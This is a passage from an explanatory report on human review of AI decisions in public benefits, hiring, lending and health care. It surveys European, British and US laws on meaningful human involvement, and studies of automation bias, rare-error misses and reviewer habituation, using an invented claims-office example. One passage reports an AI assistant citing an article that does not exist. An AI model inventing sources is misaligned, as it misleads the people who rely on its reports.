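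The law may change again in both Britain and the EU. Article 22D allows British ministers to make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not meaningful. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Its text would make clear that an organisation may automate a decision even where a person could have made it. PPC Land still described this as a proposal in August 2026.

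### Duties that remain when a person decides

An organisation cannot avoid the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight by adding a reviewer. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess people for public benefits, credit, health insurance or jobs. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build these systems. They must design each system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

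Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the systems work, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists with decisions about them. The claims office would therefore have these duties even if its reviewers read all 1,000 files carefully.

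These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Platform workers should get stronger protection sooner. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for consent. It would therefore bar platforms from automating temporary deactivations, as the Dutch authority says Uber did. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. At least every two years, they must evaluate how those systems affect individual workers.

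The directive also bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating overseers for doing their job. Few laws come so close to the requirement that reviewers face no penalty for disagreeing, though it would be hard to prove that an overseer missed a promotion as punishment for too many overrides.

Workers can ask the platform to explain and review such a decision, and the platform has two weeks to answer a review request. These rights also cover self-employed people, which matters because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers are independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and its effect will depend partly on how each does so.

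### Two American rules

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually before a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an AI system. Approvals need no such review, so the requirement covers only decisions where a mistake would deprive a patient of care.

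California's privacy regulator has written rules that work more like Article 22. They apply from January 2027 to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A business is covered if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid being covered, it needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Without such a person, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out. The rules don't cover public agencies, such as state benefit offices.

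California's definition requires the reviewer to know how to use the output and to analyse it, while Arizona's requires a particular professional to form a judgment. Neither sets a minimum time for the review. A medical director who signs several hundred denials a day could technically comply with HB 2175 while doing very little independent thinking, and a patient would struggle to find out.

### What an organisation has to prove

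| Law | What a reviewer changes | What the organisation should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Takes the decision outside the prohibition | A person with real influence examined this case before the decision took effect |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions | Meaningful involvement in each decision and, under the ICO's draft, a record of it |
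| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Does not remove the duties | People can override the system, and those assigned to oversee it have competence, training, authority and support |
| Platform Work Directive | Is compulsory for suspending or closing an account | A person took the decision, and overseers can override the system without suffering for it |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Is compulsory for denials based on medical necessity | A medical director reviewed the denial individually and used independent judgment |
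| California's rules | Takes the decision outside the notice and opt-out rules | The person understood and analysed the output and could change the decision |

An organisation can fall short because it cannot show that meaningful human involvement took place, as the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, found. Regulators find it hard to distinguish this from a lack of involvement. Tax offices often use algorithms to select people for closer checks. In its advice of October 2024, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, accepted that agencies may do this without a specific law if they have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and if a meaningful human assessment follows. In a policy response, the Belastingdienst summarised the regulator's concerns about the tools it uses for selection. One was that meaningful human intervention did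 not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

The same thing happened to Uber in 2023. It had protocols, a named team and two employees for each decision, but it lost three of the four cases because it could not show what the employees had contributed. A claims office in that position would want records of which documents the reviewer opened, how long the review took, what the reviewer added to the system's findings and how often that changed the outcome. It would also want a few cases it could describe from beginning to end. None of these records is conclusive, since a reviewer can open a payslip without reading it, but they would give a court more evidence than an organisation chart would.

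Even good records of this kind mainly prove that somebody took part. None of the six laws sets a minimum catch rate. The claims office could give its reviewers training, authority and full access to the files, document all of it, and still miss 20 wrong recommendations a day. A claimant affected by one of those errors would probably have to show that the office got her income wrong, because she could not easily argue that nobody had reviewed her claim.

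## Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

An office has to turn to experiments and field studies to learn what catch rate to expect from its reviewers. Few of these studies report a catch rate directly. Most record how often people follow an AI's advice, or how accurate their decisions are with and without it.

In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls this a classic case of automation bias, and it may have been, but frequent agreement alone doesn't prove it.

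People can also ignore good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency researchers call "algorithm aversion". An office that worries only about automation bias may welcome this as healthy scepticism, even if its reviewers are mostly changing correct decisions to wrong ones.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre on hiring and lending. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. Applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. They each also received a loan of experimental money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well each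 applicant had performed as a worker and as a borrower.

They trained AI models to predict this performance. The "generic" models used the applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 474 had advice from the fair AI, 477 had advice from the generic AI, and 460 decided alone. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant, with plus and minus signs for how each characteristic had contributed to it. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their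 chosen applicants had performed.

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, but they earned no more with AI advice than without it. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, it became a preference for men, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. The professionals ignored a lot of advice that would have made them money, yet failed to filter out the discrimination the researchers had warned them about. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

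If reviewers in the claims office behaved this way, following 55% of recommendations whether right or wrong, they would correct 22 or 23 of the day's 50 wrong recommendations and wrongly overturn about 428 of the 950 correct ones.

The experiment is better evidence of how much weight people give to an AI than of whether they can find its mistakes, because the professionals saw six facts about each applicant and had no documents, such as payslips, to check. In later interviews and workshops, some of them doubted that an AI could rate an interview and asked for more guidance on when to override. They also complained that nobody had told them whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well, and without that feedback reviewers can't find out which of their overrides were mistakes.

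### Following the advice one already agrees with

Professionals may trust an AI mainly when it agrees with them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023, *‘Just like I thought’*) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuitive judgment. Adding explanations did not affect their trust.

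In a claims office, this means that a reviewer whose first impression is right may well resist a wrong output. But a reviewer who already suspects that a claimant earns too much will find a wrong refusal convincing, and a fair system won't do much to correct her prejudice.

That prejudice may depend on who the claimant is. Gaudeul and colleagues cite an earlier series of three experiments on public-sector decisions. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias, because participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, participants tended to follow predictions of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively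 stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call "selective adherence". Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the first two experiments used ordinary citizens, so the civil servants' training or experience might also explain the difference.

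The researchers found no automation bias, but an office's reviewers could still miss many of the AI's mistakes. The test compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert, so people who accepted wrong advice from both at the same high rate would show no automation bias.

### Overrides in real jobs

Better evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a risk tool that helped call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool miscalculated some inputs about families' past contact with child welfare services, so it gave some calls the wrong score. The workers could still see the correct history in their data system. They were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, and because they were free to override it, the miscalculation had less effect.

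The calls were about real children, and the study cautions that the same workers might behave differently with hypothetical calls in a laboratory. The workers also had the correct version of the data that the tool had got wrong, which is an unusual advantage. The claims office gives its reviewers a similar advantage if it lets them open the payslips. If the family records themselves had been wrong, the workers would have had much less to go on, so the result doesn't show that people can catch every kind of error.

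Evidence from hiring suggests the opposite. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into high, middle and low scorers. Managers learned each applicant's group and were encouraged to use it, but could hire whomever they liked. Testing increased the average time that new workers stayed in the job by about 15%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

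Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a middle scorer when a high scorer was available. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to make more exceptions hired workers who left sooner on average. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those workers should have stayed at least as long. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, not only because they had better information.

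Some of the exceptions may have been good decisions. The main measure was how long workers stayed, and a manager might reasonably prefer a good worker who leaves after six months to a poor one who stays for two years. The test was also much simpler than current AI systems. Still, the study examined how managers used their discretion in thousands of ordinary decisions, in a kind of work where employers tend to assume that an experienced manager knows best.

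The two workplaces probably differed because the call workers could compare a score with the family's recorded history, while the hiring managers had their impressions of the applicants. The managers' main duty was also to fill vacancies, which gave them a reason to take someone acceptable who could start soon. An override is therefore better evidence that a reviewer caught a mistake when it is based on records rather than impressions.

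### When do explanations help?

Many organisations expect reviewers to catch more errors if the AI's recommendations come with explanations. The experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS cites as a warning, only partly supports either that expectation or the warning. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited American clinicians in 2019, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists. Each chose antidepressants in 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios came without a recommendation. In the other 12, the researchers wrote the supposed AI recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong.

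Five experts had rated 24 possible drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The table gives the clinicians' average scores.

| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, empty explanation ("based on patients' ICD-9 codes") | 0.311 |
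| Wrong recommendation, four relevant features of the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, experts' rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations made the clinicians' choices significantly worse overall, but correct ones did not significantly improve them. Across the scenarios with advice, they scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone. They would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation.

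Of the four versions of wrong advice, only the one that listed features of the patient's history led to significantly worse results than no recommendation. But the experiment doesn't establish that this explanation did more harm than wrong advice with no explanation, because the margins of error around the two results (0.262 and 0.298) overlap widely. None of the explanations tested reliably protected clinicians from bad advice.

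Later experiments used explanations written by language models, which are longer and more fluent. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to a global health competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners without that expertise. One group worked alone, another saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each entry, and a third also saw its reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended than those working alone, especially when it recommended rejection. Persuasive and consistent reasons drove much of this agreement.

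Both groups with AI did better than the people working alone, so the advice was useful, but the explanations may have made it less useful. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on the research, says that people who see explanations may make worse decisions than people who see only the recommendation. Some evaluators rejected promising ideas that an expert panel had accepted. iStart describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, but most were not experts, and experts might have been better at resisting wrong advice. Whether a health project is promising is also more debatable than whether a holiday payment counts as regular wages.

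In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 69.9% of correct advice without an explanation and 74.6% with one, a significant increase. They corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The 40% is effectively a catch rate, and it is well below the 60% in the invented claims office example.

Explanations thus made participants more willing to follow advice, but there was no sign that they helped participants tell good advice from bad. Following advice more often can still reduce errors when the AI is usually right. If the claims reviewers behaved like these participants, the office would make about 316 wrong decisions a day without explanations and about 272 with them, even though the reviewers would miss one more wrong recommendation with explanations. The AI alone would make 50. Claims reviewers would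 surely not reject so much correct advice, but the example shows why a drop in errors after adding explanations doesn't prove that oversight has improved.

How good an explanation sounds is a poor guide to its value. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Without Usefulness* that language models can turn technical explanations into text that scores highly for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. A supplier could truthfully advertise such scores to the claims office without having tested whether reviewers who read the explanations catch errors.

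Explanations are more useful when a reviewer can see from them that the advice is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large study with clinical experts, found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance, but could help when clinicians also saw maps highlighting the parts of an image that had influenced the AI. Whether an explanation was correct when the advice was correct, and incorrect when the advice was incorrect, strongly predicted how useful it was. When the advice is wrong, a reviewer can be misled by a sound explanation but may notice the error if the explanation is visibly faulty.

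*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that adds two practical conditions. Using the explanation must take less mental effort than doing the task unaided, and people must have a good reason to scrutinise the output. For the rent claim, "income above the limit" fails the first condition because the reviewer would have to recalculate the income to check it. A screen that showed the payslip with the holiday payment highlighted and labelled "regular wages" would let her spot the mistake in seconds. It would meet the second condition only if her targets left her time to check.

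### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can improve on unaided people, as it did in the health competition, and still do worse than the AI alone.

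According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, combinations of people and AI did best at creating content and at tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. Neither case fits a claims office well. Its reviewers make decisions rather than create content, and the office probably bought the system because it was faster or more accurate than they were. The experiments mostly tested older AI systems, but a more accurate AI is even harder for reviewers to improve on.

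The problem also appears in newer research. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Alex Moehring of Purdue University discussed experiments in which he gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists, with disappointing results.

An average over so many tasks doesn't show whether a particular office should keep its reviewers. The call workers reduced the harm from wrong scores because they had information that the tool had misread. In the claims office, reviewers who catch 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly change 2% of correct ones also do better than the AI alone, though they get only 11 more decisions right each day. Given the meta-analysis, though, the office shouldn't assume such an improvement without measuring it.

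### Which errors are reviewers likely to catch?

Reviewers are most likely to catch errors that they can check against evidence the AI ignored or misread. This is the clearest lesson from the child welfare calls, although the evidence comes largely from one workplace. A clerk who can compare the system's income figure with a payslip is much better placed to spot an error than a recruiter who has to judge whether a score of 62 should have been 70.

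Errors are probably also easier to catch when they are common. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model of how people divide their effort when they work with an AI. It predicts that people have less reason to pay attention as the AI improves, so a better system can produce worse results once a person is involved. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment received wrong advice in one case out of three, while the claims reviewers receive it in one out of 20. If this prediction holds, reviewers in a real office may catch a smaller share of errors than people in experiments do, even before months of use have affected them.

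The evidence on expertise is mixed, but it seems to give reviewers some protection against the AI's mistakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations, including some written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But in a 2023 study cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and wrong suggestions made them significantly less accurate whatever their level of experience.

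Knowing about AI does not replace knowing the field. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not familiar with it at all. Clinicians with greater familiarity were more confident but slightly less accurate. Two thirds of the recommendations were correct, so the most familiar clinicians were often rejecting good advice. An office that picks its most sceptical or most confident staff as reviewers could easily end up with reviewers who do the same.

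Wrong advice is hardest to catch when it agrees with the reviewer's expectations and comes with a fluent reason. The refusal of the rent claim has both features, because most refusals the reviewer sees are correct and the total on the payslip is above the limit. The payslip does list the holiday payment separately, but she is most likely to notice it if she opens the document with a specific question in mind, such as whether the total includes anything the claimant won't be paid again next month.

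## Why does oversight weaken over time?

A reviewer in the claims office who works 220 days a year sees 22,000 recommendations, about 1,100 of them wrong. Most experiments on AI advice test people in a single session, so they are a poor guide to how well she will do in her second year. By then she may pay less attention, trust the system more and be out of practice at working out a claimant's income. Her managers may also have given her more cases and made it harder to disagree with the AI.

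### Rare errors are easy to miss

Bainbridge (1983) described the basic difficulty long before offices used AI. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. If the operator can't follow the machine's calculations as they happen, she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

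Bainbridge also relied on laboratory studies of vigilance. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it (quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation*, 2020).

A reviewer in the claims office can check a recommendation by opening the payslips and adding up the wages herself, if she has ten minutes, and she has to make a decision on every case. But 95 of the 100 recommendations she reviews are correct, so most of her checks find no error, and people become worse at finding things that are rarely there.

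Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. When few of the pictures contained a tool, participants missed a far larger share of the tools and were quicker to decide that a picture had none. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Expert radiologists missed a larger share of these cancers during normal screening than six radiologists did later, when they read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer.

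The table also includes a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The mammogram figures come from a news summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

| What people looked for | Share missed when common | Share missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered pictures | 7% (in half the pictures) | 30% (in 1% of pictures) |
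| Cancers in mammograms | 12% (in half the cases) | 30% (in everyday screening) |
| Illegal items in a game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

The game is especially relevant to an office because its players looked for 78 different items, some much rarer than others, and wrong recommendations also come in many kinds. If only one of the claims office's 50 daily errors is a misclassified holiday payment, each reviewer sees that kind of error about once every two working weeks. A reviewer could remain good at spotting misread digits, which turn up every day, and still miss the holiday payment.

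Psychologists have several explanations for the effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes a model in which people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and need more evidence before they say they have found one. In this model, they can still distinguish targets from other things as well as before.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 members of the public search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and asked them after one in four displays whether they had been thinking about the task. Participants given a T in 10% of displays missed a larger share of the Ts than participants given one in 50%. In most of their analyses, the researchers attributed most of this difference to mind wandering.

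The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Making reviewers wait before they can click "accept" could help if they simply stop too soon, but a reviewer whose mind has wandered can let the timer run out without reading anything. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list an enforced delay among several remedies that failed to eliminate the effect in earlier experiments.

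*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), however, found that many misses in such experiments are hasty responses, which people correct if they get the chance. That could explain some wrong clicks in a claims office, but it is less likely to explain the missed cancers, since radiologists don't normally report a mammogram by pressing one of two keys. Kunar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that attention may not decline over a session among professional mammogram readers, who have a strong reason to care about the result.

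Nobody in these studies reviewed benefit files, so the claims office can't assume the percentages apply to its own reviewers. It should still expect them to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so when the supplier improves the AI, reviewers could become more likely to miss the errors that remain.

Suppose a new version of the AI makes 10 wrong recommendations a day, down from 50, and the reviewers catch 40% of them, down from 60%. They now miss six errors a day instead of 20. If they still wrongly change 2% of the correct recommendations, they add about 20 errors, and the office makes 26 wrong decisions where the AI alone would have made 10. Reviewers who expect fewer errors will probably override less often too. If they wrongly changed only 0.5% of the correct recommendations, they would add about five errors, for a total of 11. Claimants would be much better off than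 before, but the improvement would come from the AI rather than the reviewers.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* argues that as AI makes fewer errors, an organisation has to spend more to keep people vigilant, and that professional norms alone aren't enough.

### A run of correct outputs

It is sensible to rely more on a system that keeps being right. A reviewer who has checked the system's addition 500 times and found no mistakes has good reason to stop checking it. She has much less reason to stop checking how the system classifies payments, but to her both look like the same system getting things right.

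Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw less value in checking after the AI had repeatedly succeeded. Some hadn't noticed that they were checking less. One realised it only when the AI cited an article that did not exist, which prompted them to start verifying again. In an experiment by Qian and Wexler (2024), people came to rely more on a conversational AI over the course of a single task.

In Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. This finding is directly relevant to the claims office, where the system gives the reviewer a direct answer ("refuse") 100 times a day. Spatola's article doesn't give the size of the effect or the number of participants, so it supports the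 claim that reliance grows but not an estimate of how fast.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 programmers as they reviewed changes that AI coding agents proposed to public software projects. Like a claims reviewer, these programmers could approve the AI's work or object to it. The study covers 11,429 reviews, and each programmer reviewed at least ten changes within a seven-month period.

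Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews of an AI's code changes into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and the last tenth of their reviews, the reviewers' average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Their median response time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but Yu and colleagues suggest that the AI's changes were waiting in a longer queue.

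In the same projects, approvals of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. There was also no decrease in the size of the AI's changes that might have made them easier to approve.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers inspected less after repeated good experiences. But they acknowledge that they could not measure code quality and that the AI agents received updates during 2025. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

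The study's main argument against this possibility is that reviewers with justified trust would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, which weakens the argument. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but this would be likely even if they inspected the code just as closely, because approvals usually need fewer comments than objections.

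Only about half the reviewers (52%) became more approving, while 28% became less so and the rest stayed the same. In the last tenth of their reviews, they approved only 42.4% of the time, which is too low a rate to suggest rubber-stamping. The study provides good evidence that reviewers' behaviour toward an AI changes with experience, but weaker evidence that this change was a mistake.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of how people review AI-written code, found that the approval rate changed steadily, without sudden shifts. If benefit reviewers behave similarly, a manager who waits for a sudden collapse in their work may never see one.

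### What reviewers don't hear about

A reviewer judges the AI partly by the errors she catches, so the more errors she misses, the more reliable it seems to her. Suppose she reviews 100 recommendations a day and five are wrong. If she catches three, the AI seems to be wrong 3% of the time. If her catch rate falls to 20%, she catches only one, and the AI seems to be wrong 1% of the time. She then has more apparent reason to trust it, even though its actual error rate is still 5%.

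The office could correct this impression by telling reviewers about successful appeals. But an appeal may take months and go to a different team, and many people never appeal. The woman with the holiday payment might accept the refusal and borrow money for her rent. The reviewer who wrongly approved the refusal would then think it was another correct recommendation.

Missed errors could make the AI seem more reliable, which could then lead reviewers to miss even more errors. Becker and colleagues provide some support for the second step. In a search task where targets were rare, they added extra displays that always contained a target, and participants then missed fewer of the ordinary targets. They attribute this mainly to participants believing that targets were more common, rather than to feedback on the extra displays. If that is right, a reviewer who believes that errors are rare will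 search less effectively, even if she is wrong.

An experiment by Kunar and colleagues gives more mixed support. People without medical training searched 500 mammogram images, 4% of which contained a cancer. Some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling images with cancer from those without.

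Others were told, also falsely, that they were doing better than average. They missed no more cancers than the people without feedback, so believing they were doing well did not make them careless. This is some evidence against the vicious circle, although each group had only 20 people and did the task once. The circle may not operate in every office, but an office that never tells its reviewers what they missed has no way to interrupt it.

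### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer also needs to know how to do the work that the AI now does. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a process behaves mainly by using it and seeing the results, and that automation takes away that practice. After three years of the AI calculating every claimant's income, a reviewer may struggle to do it herself when a payslip looks odd.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested how people manage after losing an AI's help. In randomised experiments, 1,222 participants worked on arithmetic and reading comprehension. Those with an AI did better at first, but once the researchers took it away, they did worse than people who had never had it and gave up more often.

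For a claims reviewer, giving up early may be a bigger problem than getting a sum wrong, because some errors take effort to find. For example, a holiday payment may be on the second page of a payslip, and she can't tell how it affects the claim until she looks up the rule on one-off payments. If she is used to the AI giving her the answer, she may stop at the first page and miss the payment.

These experiments can't show that a long-serving reviewer has lost a skill. Participants may have done worse partly because losing the AI annoyed or discouraged them, which would also explain why they gave up. In addition, they were solving problems with an AI's help rather than checking its answers.

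*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) studied a task closer to checking, in which participants had to tell real news from fake. They were more accurate while discussing the news with an AI. When they later worked alone, they had become worse at spotting fake content, though no worse at recognising real content. An average across both tasks would have partly hidden the decline. A claims reviewer could likewise remain good at recognising correct recommendations, which are most of what she sees, while getting worse at spotting the few incorrect ones that her review is meant to catch.

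*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that long use of AI wears down the skills, vigilance and critical thinking that a reviewer needs. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI's actions stop paying close attention to them. This is a position paper, and much of the recent work it draws on concerns people who use AI to write text or code.

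Mitchell and colleagues point out that newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. In a claims office, a new reviewer who learns the income rules by watching what the AI accepts and refuses could also learn its mistakes. After a few months of seeing the AI wrongly count holiday pay as regular income, she might think this is the rule and miss the error even when she opens every payslip.

Whether and how quickly reviewers lose the skill that checking requires depends a good deal on how much time the office gives them. A reviewer who reads 35 files a day in full gets plenty of practice at working out incomes, while one who clicks through 100 summaries gets almost none.

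### More cases and fewer people

Offices often buy AI to save labour. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which covers recruitment tools in Britain, notes that these tools necessarily reduce human involvement because their makers design them to reduce human work. If the claims office handles 1,000 cases a day without obvious trouble, someone will eventually ask whether it still needs ten reviewers.

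The table shows what happens if the office cuts its staff and keeps the same caseload. Each reviewer still has 420 minutes a day and spends ten minutes on a full reading and one minute on a skim. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error in a full reading and 38.5% of errors in a skim, which gives the 60% catch rate with ten reviewers.

| Reviewers | Cases each | Files the office reads in full | Catch rate | Errors missed each day |
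|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 350 | 60% | 20 |
| 8 | 125 | 256 | 54% | 23 |
| 5 | 200 | 120 | 46% | 27 |

Halving the staff saves five salaries but means reviewers miss seven more errors a day. A manager would notice the savings at once, but she would not notice the errors without a separate check, because the office would still decide 1,000 cases. These figures are probably optimistic because they assume that reviewers who skim 176 files a day do it as well as those who skim 65.

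*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that. Drawing on automation research, it explains that people with a high workload have less attention for monitoring and take much longer to detect errors. Dealing with those errors then adds to the workload. In the claims office, a wrongly refused claim can come back as a complaint, and one of the five remaining reviewers may have to handle it.

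Targets and growing caseloads have the same effect as staff cuts. Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for the individual to rely on the system.

### When the AI changes

A software update can also make a well-trained reviewer less useful. Suppose the office trains its reviewers to check holiday pay because the system mishandles one-off payments. The supplier then fixes that fault, but the new version sometimes treats fortnightly wages as weekly, which doubles the claimant's apparent income. The reviewers keep checking holiday pay and find that the system now gets it right, so they trust it more, even though it now makes an error they haven't been trained to look for.

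Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that this worry is realistic. In one, participants looked for either a T or an O, and the extra displays contained one letter more often than the other. Participants improved more at finding the more common letter. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that participants had learned to direct their attention towards shapes like that letter, and were not looking at more of the display. Letters on a screen are much simpler than payslips, but a reviewer who knows what kind of error to expect may be searching for that error rather than reading the whole file.

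Training reviewers once can't keep oversight from weakening when the AI system changes. An office would have to find out from its supplier when each change happens and what it affects, look for new errors, and then tell reviewers what to watch for. Until it has done so, its estimates of the AI's error rate and of the share of errors its reviewers catch are for the previous version of the system.

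### Polish job centres

The Polish job centres show how managers can suppress disagreement that the rules permit. An algorithm categorised unemployed people by data such as age, education and work history. Client advisers were supposed to supervise it and change a category when it didn't fit the person.

According to the EDPS, advisers could not meaningfully supervise the system in practice. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The system also presented its results in a way that made it hard for advisers to judge whether a person had been put in the right category.

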